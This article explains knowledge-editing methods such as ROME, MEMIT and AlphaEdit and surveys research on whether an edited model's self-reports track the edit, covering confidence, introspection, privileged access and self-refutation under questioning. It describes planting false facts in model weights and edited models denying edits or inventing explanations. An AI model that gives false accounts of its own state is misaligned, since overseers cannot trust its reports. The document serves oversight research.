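# Do language models' reports about their own knowledge follow edits to their weights?

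## What is changed in the model, and what can it be asked about the change?

Knowledge editing is a family of methods for changing particular facts in a large language model after its training has finished. Engineers use it to correct an error, to bring an outdated fact up to date or, in research, to insert a falsehood and study the effect, all without the cost of training the model again. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, express the aim as a pair of conditions. If θ is the original model, θ′ the edited one and k the target of the edit, the two models should differ on k and agree on everything else:

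$$\theta'(k) \neq \theta(k), \qquad \theta'(k') = \theta(k') \ \text{ for all } k' \neq k.$$

The conditions concern facts about the world, such as where a tower stands. A language model can also answer questions about itself, such as whether it knows where the tower stands, how sure it is, why it thinks so, and whether anyone has altered it. The conditions give little guidance on how an edit should affect these answers, called self-reports. Read literally, the second condition even requires an edited model to keep denying that anyone has edited it.

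### Weights, activations and facts

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for calculating with them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one conversation to the next. To process a text, the model splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token at each of its layers. These temporary values are called activations. A surgical edit is a small, targeted change to the weights, meant to alter one fact and leave the rest alone. Because it changes the weights, it lasts across conversations, while a disturbance of the activations affects only the text being processed.

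Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward module (often called an MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately.

Researchers who study model editing usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, stands in the city of, Paris). The fact shows up in the model as a high probability that "Paris" comes next after the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", not as an entry in a list of triples. Editing the fact to place the tower in Rome means making "Rome" the likely continuation instead.

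### How ROME moves the Eiffel Tower

The best-known surgical method is ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing (the pun on the city is an accident of the example). In 2022 Meng, Bau and colleagues, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced it together with causal tracing, a technique for finding the activations on which the recall of a fact depends. Tracing changes no weights. It compares three passes of one prompt through the model:

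1. In the clean pass the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researchers record every activation.
2. In the corrupted pass they add random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower" before the first layer. The model loses its grip on the subject, and the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the restored pass they repeat the corrupted one but put back a single clean activation, at one token and one layer, and let the calculation run on. If "Paris" recovers, that activation carried something the answer needed.

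Meng's team did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, could already complete correctly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports in its appendices that the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean pass and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring one activation at layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, raised that probability by 8.7 percentage points. An effect this large was unexpected so early in the sentence, before the model has processed the words that specify which property to give. Feed-forward modules accounted for most of the effect there, with a peak of 6.6 points against 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers look up properties of a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of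 the sentence.

ROME bases its edit on this account, treating one such module as a store of keys and values. Inside the module, a first matrix and a simple nonlinear function produce a vector k, the key, which encodes the subject. A second matrix W turns the key into a vector v, the value, which encodes what the model recalls about the subject. Storing many facts means choosing one W so that Wk ≈ v for every pair. ROME changes the tower's stored location in three steps.

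The researchers first compute the key, k\*. They run about fifty short random texts through the model, each followed by the tower's name, record the key at the name's last token for each, and take the average.

Next they search for a value, v\*. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the module's output by gradient descent (repeated small steps in whichever direction improves the result) until the model completes the prompt with "Rome". A second term in the objective penalises any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

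Last, they change W so that it returns v\* for k\* while disturbing its other pairs as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one exact constraint, and it has a closed solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

Here C = KKᵀ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and the team estimated it from Wikipedia. The added matrix is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row. When the edited matrix multiplies k\*, the denominator cancels and gives the intended output, Ŵk\* = Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*. For any other key k, the output moves in the same direction Λ, scaled by (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small for most keys and larger for keys that resemble the tower's.

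The objective has no term for confidence, reasons or awareness of change, which suggests that a self-report can follow the edit only if the computation behind it uses the altered value. The question "How sure are you that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome?" contains the tower's name, so it will produce a key close to k\*. "Has anyone changed what you know?" doesn't mention the tower, so the edited matrix may process it almost exactly as the original matrix would.

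Experiments with ordinary facts show the same dependence on the name. A post on the forum LessWrong, *But is it really in Rome?*, describes tests, mostly in GPT-2, of an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome. When the prompt named the tower, the model wrote as though the tower stood in Rome. When the prompt was about Rome's famous sights and didn't name the tower, the model still mentioned the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. In another test, the edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, but the model went back to French when the prompt identified her by one of her films. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that ROME changes an association in only one direction and that the reverse direction needs a second edit.

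There is also doubt about whether ROME replaces a fact at all. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with edit success for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. If an edit works by rewriting the place that holds the fact, it should work best where tracing finds the fact, but at ROME's usual layer the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, the edited model still contains Paris, but Rome outweighs it when the model answers. Whether the remaining Paris can affect the model's confidence estimate, or what it says when it reconsiders an answer, needs to be tested, but there is at least a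 reason to expect answers and self-reports to differ.

### Larger edits and other kinds of change

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), can edit thousands at once by spreading the change over several layers, the third to the eighth in GPT-J. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the new association to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT finds the best overall fit to new and old associations together, which allows a closed-form solution for a whole batch. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new answer was the model's top prediction 96.7% of the time with MEMIT, compared with 21.0% when ROME was applied one fact after another.

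*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) protects old knowledge more strictly. Before adding a change Δ to the weights, it multiplies Δ by a projection matrix P such that ΔPK₀ = 0, where K₀ holds the keys of the knowledge to be preserved, sampled from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. This would leave the module's output for those keys unchanged, but in practice the output can change slightly because the method also ignores directions in which the keys vary very little. After 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit had a success score of 98.9%, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT.

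These gains depend on the model and the number of edits. *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that ROME and MEMIT lost almost all their success over a long series of edits to Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit did best among the older methods, but on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct its score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell to between 0.33 and 0.58. A strange self-report from a model in that state could reflect general damage rather than the edited fact.

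Other ways of changing a model are less precise. Ordinary fine-tuning continues the model's training on new examples and may shift any of its weights. One variant, synthetic document fine-tuning, implants a fact by training on many generated documents in which the fact is true. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has some specified knowledge. Results from one kind of change do not necessarily hold for another. For example, a thousand generated travel guides, histories and quizzes could present the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome in many different contexts, whereas a ROME edit responds to a single key.

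### What the standard tests ask

*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that work on editing has traditionally measured three properties. Their names vary from author to author, but for the tower they come to this:

- **Success** (also efficacy or reliability): the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome".
- **Paraphrase** (generalisation): it also gives "Rome" when the wording changes, as in "Where would a visitor find the Eiffel Tower?"
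- **Unrelated facts** (locality or specificity): it still places the Louvre in Paris.

CounterFact, the dataset of deliberately false facts that accompanied ROME, supplies two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for each edit. On 7,500 of its records, GPT-2 XL after a ROME edit passed the success test 100.0% of the time and the paraphrase test 96.4% of the time. It kept the right answer for 75.4% of the neighbours, against 78.1% before editing. Plain fine-tuning on the new fact also scored 100.0% on the success test, but the model then gave the right answer for only 40.4% of the neighbours.

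The bar for success is lower than these figures suggest. Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful when the new object is more probable than the old one, so "Rome" at 31% and "Paris" at 30% would pass. Hase and colleagues use a more demanding score, the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{Rome}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Rome})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Rome})}.$$

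If the probability of "Rome" rises from 2% to 90%, the score is 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90. ROME averages 99% on this measure in GPT-J, so its edits have a strong effect on what they directly target.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had got wrong, then let the edited model answer freely. It gave the correct answer 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. They trace most of the gap to two common testing practices. Teacher forcing feeds the model the correct answer token by token, so an early mistake cannot cause later ones, and truncation cuts the output off at the length of the expected answer. Truncation matters more for self-reports. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can answer "Rome", add that the tower overlooks the Seine, and still pass,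 because the test discards everything after the first word. Two of the methods, GRACE and WISE, lost most of their apparent success because the edited model gave the right answer and then added false material.

None of the three tests requires the model to report on its own knowledge. Some newer tests come closer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) has the edited model judge whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. This takes more than producing the target word, but the question is still about Darrieux. In *Towards Meta-Cognitive Knowledge Editing for Multimodal LLMs*, Fan, Pan and colleagues (2025) include a level called "self-awareness" in a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text. They score it by checking whether the model gives the new answer under a counterfactual assumption and returns to the old one when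 the assumption is removed. With the model MiniGPT-4, their own method reached 98.2% on the first part and 34.3% on the second. The score is a useful measure of flexibility, but the test never requires the model to report what it knows.

An edited model's answer is easiest to mistake for a self-report when the edit is meant to erase information. For one dataset of private information, Zhang and colleagues count an edit as successful if the model responds "I don't know". That phrase is the target text of the edit, installed in the same way as "Rome", and a model could produce it without any other sign that it had registered a gap in its knowledge. The editing method ROME got Llama-2-7b-chat to produce the phrase in 85% of cases, but the model kept its original answers to only about half of the questions that the edit should not have affected.

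### Five things to ask the edited model

Stating the fact is the simplest thing an overseer can ask for, and the other reports depend on it. If the model still says "Paris", there is little point in asking how it explains Rome. The remaining four concern its confidence, its ability to answer, its reasons and its history. For the relocated tower they would look like this:

| Question to the model | A report that follows the edit | A report that does not |
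|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | "Rome", including when the questioner asks again | "Paris", or "Rome" with a later slide back to Paris |
| How sure are you that it is in Rome? | About as sure as the unedited model was of Paris | Barely sure, or surer of Paris than of Rome |
| Could you correctly answer a question about its location? | "Yes", as before the edit | "No", although the model answers "Rome" every time |
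| Why do you place it in Rome? | An admission that it makes the connection but can cite no source | The tower's Parisian history, or an invented Roman one |
| Has anyone changed what you know about the tower? | "Yes, its location", where the unedited model says "no" | "No" after the edit, or "yes" both before and after it |

The third question is a test of what psychologists call a feeling of knowing, a judgement made before answering about whether one knows the answer. Changing the tower's location in the model is a poor test of this, because the right report is "yes" both before and after the edit, and a model that always says "yes" would pass. Erasing the location is a better test, because the report should then change to "no".

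A model's explanation of its answer may agree with the edit without correctly describing where the answer came from, or the reverse. The edited model was never trained on a text that put the tower in Rome; it gives that answer because someone altered one of its weight matrices. If it said that Roman engineers built the tower for a world's fair, the explanation would agree with the new fact but give a false account of the answer's origin.

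Some of these reports have been studied, but mostly in models that had not been edited in this way. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models were well calibrated in judging their own knowledge, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right, and Lindsey (2025), who reported signs of introspection in models after disturbing their activations. Neither result shows what happens when the change is in the weights and concerns a single fact. Hahami and colleagues (2025) also found that models lean towards "yes" when asked whether they have detected interference. If the model edited to place the tower in Rome answers "yes" to the last question in the table, that is therefore weak evidence until the same question has been put to the model that still places it in Paris.

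## What would show that a self-report follows the change?

A self-report follows a change if it shifts in the way the change warrants and stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Testing this requires the original model, the edited model, and questions about both the edited facts and facts that the edit should not have affected. Both models get every question in the same words and in a fresh conversation, so that only the weights differ.

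Suppose researchers move 100 landmarks in a model, ask about each one whether anyone has changed what the model knows about it, and get "yes" for 70. If the original model also said "yes" for 68 of them, the edits explain almost nothing. If the original said "yes" for only 5, the result looks better, but the edited model may now say "yes" for 70 out of 100 untouched landmarks too. It has then become readier to say "yes", and its answers still carry no information about which facts changed. A simple score covers both cases. With r for the original model's share of "yes" answers and r′ for the edited model's,

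$$T = \big[r'_{\text{edited}} - r_{\text{edited}}\big] - \big[r'_{\text{untouched}} - r_{\text{untouched}}\big].$$

In the last case, if the original also answered "yes" for 5 of the untouched landmarks, T = 65 − 65 = 0 percentage points.

### Why a true report is not enough

A model can describe itself correctly without drawing on anything specific to itself. Its training text contains a lot about AI assistants, and a guess based on that text will often be right. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve unedited models behaved in nine evaluations (how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for example) and asked the models to predict their own rates. The predictions hardly correlated with the behaviour (r = 0.04, where 1 is perfect). Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same question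 about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation, 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave a higher one, 0.35. Most of what the models got right about themselves was true of AI assistants in general.

A model can also draw conclusions about itself by reading its own output. For example, it could write a sentence, find it erratic and conclude that its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, is high. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a "lightweight" definition, under which an accurate report counts as introspection if the internal state it describes helped to cause it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objects that anybody could read the sentence and reach the same conclusion. It reserves the term for processes more reliable than any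 that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. This stricter standard is privileged access, which means that the model can report something about itself that an observer with the same text and comparable resources could not work out as well.

A self-report can track an edit without privileged access. After answering that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, an edited model might detect a conflict between that answer and old knowledge that survived the edit, and report that someone has tampered with it. That report could track the edit, but it would add little for an overseer who can see the answer and look up the correct one. It could still help an overseer who doesn't know the correct answer.

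### Controls

Four comparisons help to separate these possibilities.

| Control | What the researchers do | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Sham edit | Go through the whole procedure but leave the weights alone, or "move" the tower to Paris | A report that responds to the wording or setting of the test |
| Random change of equal size | Add random numbers to the same matrix, as large overall as the real edit | A report that responds to general damage |
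| Another model as observer | Give a second model the same information and ask it about the first | Knowledge that any comparable model would have |
| Text-only observer | Train a simple classifier on the words of the test alone | Clues in the choice of facts or the phrasing |

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, included versions of the first two when training a model to describe weight changes. Those changes came from fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, so they were less targeted than a surgical edit. In each batch of 64 training cases, 8 contained no change and 8 contained random noise, and the model had to learn to make no specific claims about either. The questions were general requests to summarise what had changed, so they didn't hint at the content. A test of ROME would need noise matched to the edit in rank as well as size, because a rank-one change affects some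 inputs strongly and most hardly at all, whereas ordinary noise affects all inputs slightly.

When the question is held fixed, a text-only observer must give the same answer before and after the edit, so it can't explain a difference between the two models' answers. But it can explain success at picking out the edited facts from a list. If every edited fact is a famous falsehood and every untouched one is true, a classifier could sort them from the statements alone.

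### Ranking cases and being calibrated

Many of the studies score reports by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model rates six facts from 0 to 100 for how likely it is that someone edited them. The three edited facts get 90, 70 and 40, and the three untouched ones get 60, 30 and 20. The edited fact has the higher rating in eight of the nine possible pairs of an edited and an untouched fact (all but 40 against 60), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

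Halving all six ratings would leave the AUROC the same, because only their order counts. Calibration depends on the level of confidence. A model that assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC but is far too confident in its wrong answers. If a model instead assigns 50% to everything and is right half the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is only 0.5. An edit could damage one property without affecting the other, so a test of confidence should measure calibration error as well.

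Comparing AUROC scores also reveals a problem with using another model as the observer when both models tend to get the same questions right. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. They compared these with probes that made the same prediction from a different model's activations. Over all questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe could use signs of the observer's own success to predict the other model's. On the questions where only one model succeeded, a model's own activations predicted its factual accuracy better. The margin was small, between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC for four models on the TriviaQA quiz dataset, averaged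 over layers. In mathematics there was no consistent advantage.

That is a reason to interpret *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) cautiously. In that paper, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct better than Llama itself did, but agreement between the two models could have hidden some private knowledge in Llama. Surgical editing can avoid this problem because the original model can serve as the observer, and it will disagree with the edited model about the edited fact. However, Ashuach's team read activations, and information that a probe can find there does not necessarily reach the model's answers.

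### Models that predict their own behaviour

The best evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model for the next country in a list such as "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked what the second character of its answer to that prompt would be. If the model answers "Togo", the right prediction is "o". They also asked whether a number would be even or whether a choice would favour wealth. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

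Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The team then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on new kinds of task. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. For comparison, the team trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% on itself. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. For GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

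The self-predictions also contained information about probabilities that the training examples had left out. If a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second character is "a". On one such task, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points after Llama was trained on its own behavior. When GPT-4o was trained on Llama's behavior and predicted the same probabilities, the gap was still 21.3 points.

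A second experiment comes close to a test of tracking. Binder's team took the GPT-4o model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 samples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour. This changed how the model answered, but the samples contained no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. So the predictions shifted towards the new behaviour, although more than 40% matched neither. The main results don't show whether predictions stayed the same where behaviour had not changed, which tracking also requires.

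Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by computing the answer it would give and then reading off the property. If so, this method should also work for some surgical edits. Asked for the second letter of its answer to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", the original model should reply "a", from Paris, and a model edited to place the tower in Rome should reply "o", because the question names the tower. Simulation would not help the model report whether anyone had changed it, since no answer about the tower contains that information.

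A cruder process might produce similar results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to begin its answer to each of 500 questions with a randomly assigned word. The training did not include asking the model what its first word would be, but when asked, it tended to give the assigned word. The paper suggests that the model had linked each prompt to a word and produced that word when the prompt appeared inside a question about the model itself.

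This training also has limits. Binder's models could not predict features of long outputs, such as the name of a story's main character. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the training and raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy at predicting its behaviour on single prompts from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its descriptions of how it tends to behave across many situations hardly improved (the correlation went from 0.18 to 0.19). They add that the training changes the behaviour it teaches the model to predict, so a model can end up partly describing how it behaved before the training.

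### Resemblance and simpler explanations

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for privileged access without any such training. They measured the preferences of 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, between pairs of sentences in two ways. They directly measured the difference in the log probabilities each model gave the two sentences, and they also asked the model, for instance, which was the better English sentence. If models can inspect their own knowledge, model A's answers should match A's probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model B.

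On 294 sentence pairs the models disagreed on, a model's answers fitted its own probabilities only about as well as they fitted those of a sibling trained from a different random starting point. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result, including with random strings of words that have no correct continuation.

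Song and colleagues object that Binder's team did not control for resemblance. A model is more like itself than like any other model, so Llama could beat GPT-4o at predicting Llama simply because GPT-4o is a very different model. Running the comparison in both directions rules out greater ability as the explanation, and the levelling-off rules out a shortage of examples, but neither rules out resemblance. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their answers predicted their behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, but the other models all came from different families, so the same objection applies.

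Still, the two results conflict less than they seem to, because Binder's models predicted themselves poorly before training and Song's models had no training in self-prediction. Song and colleagues also accept that larger, closed models might behave differently. Neither study compared two nearly identical models with a known difference between them, but a surgical edit creates such a pair. If the original model, shown the same text and given the same training, predicts the edited model's answers about the tower as well as the edited model does, there is no reason to think the edited model has privileged access to the edit.

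Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, go further and ask whether the tests require a model to look inward. One experiment they re-examine uses facts from ROME's CounterFact dataset. The prompt contradicted something the model knew, and the model had to classify how strongly each belief registered in its activations, using three categories. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer had processed them. On the strength of the stored belief, the classifier scored 50% to Llama 3-70B's 46%, and 57% to Gemma 3-27B's 48%. Because it outscored the models using only the names, the task can be done at this level without privileged access to the activations, though the models may still have used it.

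Experiments that disturb activations raise similar doubts. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that a probe could often locate the disturbance even in an untrained network.

Singh and colleagues also require that the report come from a representation of the model's own processing, not just from the processing itself. Self-simulation fails this requirement because the model only computes "Rome" and extracts a letter from it. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value passes a threshold would also fail, however often it was right. The requirement is defensible as a definition of introspection, but Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for it. The threshold rule could still be useful to an overseer, as long as nothing other than the reported change raised the value. Applying a random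 change of equal size would test that condition. Tracking is the more practical standard for edited models, if the tests include such controls.

### What the right report would be

A before-and-after comparison requires knowing what the model should say after the edit, and the edit alone doesn't determine that. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) compares editing to belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational person should absorb new information. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. An edit that puts Seattle's Space Needle in London gives no source or evidence, so it is unclear whether the tower moved, London has a copy, or the history books are wrong. What the model should conclude also depends on its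 other beliefs, which researchers rarely check.

To get a definite answer key, Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world. They generated sentences about people and places in which some properties made others likely, such as a person's university and occupation, and trained a model with 83 million weights on them. A Bayesian calculation then gave the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold after each edit. For a person's occupation it adds up the possibilities for where they studied:

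$$p(\text{job}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{job} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school}).$$

Suppose the edit makes the reasoner 95% sure that a person attended a different university, leaving a 5% chance that they attended the original one. If 60% of graduates from the different university become politicians, compared with 10% from the original, the reasoner should put the chance that this person is a politician at 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 58%.

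The researchers edited the model by rank-one fine-tuning of its feed-forward matrices, which is close to a surgical edit. The edited model gave the new fact every time. Where the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the right answer in only 1% of cases, compared with 97% for the corresponding answers before the edit. It gave the new university but still gave the old career, even though the correct answers were clearly defined. The authors acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

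It is also unclear how confident a model should be after an edit. The Bayesian reasoner's confidence depends on how much evidence the edit represents, and Hase and colleagues had to choose a figure (in one version, 1,000 fresh observations). Ordinary edits don't come with such a figure. Expecting a model to be as sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome as it was that the tower is in Paris is a sensible convention, but it treats one edit as equal to all the training text about the tower. A model can also express 80% confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 80% or by always adding "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change the probability without changing the statement.

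Self-reports are easier to check than beliefs about the world, because researchers can compare many of them with what the edited model does. They can count how often it answers "Rome", test whether it can answer a question it claimed it could answer, and consult their records of which facts they changed. Suppose the edited model puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome but gives directions to it from a Paris metro station. Philosophers may disagree about what the model ought to believe about the route, but if it reports that its answers about the tower are inconsistent, it is correct.

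## Does an edited model stand by the new fact when questioned?

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome stands by the new fact if it keeps giving that answer when questioned. An overseer who doubts the answer will usually ask again, object or ask for more detail, and any of these can expose the edit. A targeted edit probably leaves much of the old knowledge in the weights, and a longer conversation gives that knowledge more chances to affect the answer.

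It isn't obvious that an edited model should stand by the new fact, since the edit comes with no evidence and a great deal of training text puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris. Going back to "Paris" may be the model's most reasonable answer about the world, but that answer no longer follows the edit. Most experiments use false facts, which makes it hard to tell a failed edit from a sensible correction.

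### When the old answer comes back

In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested edited facts in conversation. They used MEMIT to insert 50 false facts into Llama-2-7B-chat, one at a time, and chose only edits that had initially succeeded. GPT-4 then played a user who chatted about related subjects and gradually approached the edited fact without revealing the new answer. In 38% of the dialogues, the edited model gave the new answer, then denied it and returned to the old one. In another 22%, it withdrew the new answer without settling on either. Human annotators found no such confusion in 36%.

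One edit changed the author of Stephen King's novel *Misery* to Richard Dawkins. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's profession, the model correctly identified him as a biologist. That fact fitted badly with the edit and was enough to make the model contradict itself about who wrote the novel. The annotators also found obvious inventions in 78% of the dialogues. In 16%, the model described something real as fictional, for example calling the actress Ellie Kemper a character played by Elizabeth Banks.

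Ma and colleagues also challenged edited models on a larger scale, using one prompt that questioned the new answer and another that rejected it and suggested the old one. On the CounterFact dataset, the share of responses containing the new answer fell from 99.9% for both editing methods to 16.9% for ROME and 24.2% for MEMIT. The old answer appeared in 40.7% of responses for ROME and 33.9% for MEMIT. The declines were smaller in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, where the share containing the new answer fell to 44.8% for ROME and from 85.8% to 58.7% for MEMIT.

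Part of this may have little to do with editing, since chat models often back down when a user objects, and one of the two prompts included the old answer. The same study's results for IKE, which changes no weights and instead puts the new fact and worked examples into the prompt, are consistent with this. IKE scored 93.2% when the researchers placed a long passage about the subject before the question (against 81.2% for MEMIT and 55.7% for ROME), but only 1.3% when they openly expressed doubt. The main results cover only edited models, so they don't show how often the original model would have abandoned a true answer under the same pressure.

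The facts chosen for testing may make editing look easier than it is. Even with examples to guide it, the unedited Llama gave the original answer to only 57.0% of the CounterFact prompts, so many of the edits replaced facts the model hardly knew. Edits to subjects with popular Wikipedia pages were less likely than average to hold up when the prompt was rephrased, by around 14% for ROME and 11% for MEMIT. Old knowledge should be hardest to suppress for well-known subjects like the Eiffel Tower.

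### Measuring self-refutation

Newer models and editing methods have a similar problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, measured self-refutation, in which a model asserts an edited fact and then denies it in the same answer without returning to it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with false facts from MQuAKE, a dataset built for editing experiments. After an AdaLoRA edit, for example, a model stated that cricket was created in Australia, then explained that it was actually created in England.

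A second language model judged whether each response asserted the new answer, whether it explicitly denied that answer, and whether it ended up committed to it. A response counted as self-refutation only if it both asserted and denied the new answer and did not end up committed to it. This rule excludes responses that mention Rome only to explain why it is wrong, as well as those that waver and then return to Rome.

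The researchers questioned the models in two ways. In direct questions, they asked for the fact and told the model to think step by step. In adversarial questions, they offered the old and new answers as options and also told the model to describe the subject, which makes it recall its older knowledge in the same response. For example, the model would describe the Eiffel Tower and choose between Paris and Rome. The researchers varied the order of the options and instructions.

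When asked only direct questions, Llama refuted itself after 4.1% to 29.3% of edits, depending on the method. Adversarial questions raised these rates sharply. The table shows the percentage of edits that led to self-refutation under either kind of question. The ranges cover groups of edits from different parts of the dataset.

| Method | Llama, false facts | Llama, real updates | Qwen, false facts | Qwen, real updates |
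|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 24.2–40.8 | 6.3–12.3 | 26.6–33.5 | 9.2–10.7 |
| EMMET | 22.9–41.9 | 4.2–11.7 | 25.9–42.0 | 14.5–17.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4–37.9 | 5.4–7.9 | 30.8–44.7 | 27.2–30.1 |
| AdaLoRA | 45.1–57.6 | 16.4–17.2 | 29.2–42.0 | 20.1–22.2 |
| WISE | 19.3–30.8 | 7.8–9.5 | 50.0–84.8 | 23.9–33.7 |
| CaKE | 13.9–15.0 | not reported | 28.6–45.1 | not reported |
| CODE | 6.5–11.9 | 0.5 | 4.4–5.8 | 0.5 |

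MEMIT, the closely related EMMET, and AlphaEdit make targeted changes to specific weights. AdaLoRA fine-tunes a small number of parameters, WISE routes questions about edited facts to separate weights, and CaKE trains on extra reasoning examples. CODE is Li and colleagues' own method.

These rates depend a good deal on how the researchers counted. They marked an edit as a failure if even one response was self-refuting, however many others stood by the new fact. If each of five questions had an independent 7% chance of producing self-refutation, about 30% of edits would fail. But the researchers also left out every edit for which the model never gave the new answer when asked directly. After AlphaEdit edits, Llama got only 37% to 46% of the individual facts right, so many of its edits had probably failed before self-refutation could occur.

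### An unedited model that starts with the wrong answer

Self-refutation could come from damage to the weights during editing, or from old knowledge that the edit left intact. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues made the original, unedited model begin its response with the false answer and then let it continue freely. For an edit that changed the actress Kelly McGillis's citizenship to Austrian, the forced opening was "The answer is Austria." The model went on, "However, this is incorrect," and gave her citizenship as American. The unedited Qwen refuted itself in 95.6% of cases.

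The paper treats the forced opening as an ideal edit because it guarantees the new answer and damages nothing, and concludes that self-refutation is an inherent flaw of inserting isolated facts. The experiment does show that self-refutation can occur without damage. But it doesn't show that the flaw is inherent to inserting facts, because the forced opening doesn't change what the model knows. The model's weights still support the answer "the United States", and the experiment only puts a wrong answer at the start of its response. An overseer would want an honest model to correct that answer, so a rate of 95.6% could equally be a good score for self-correction.

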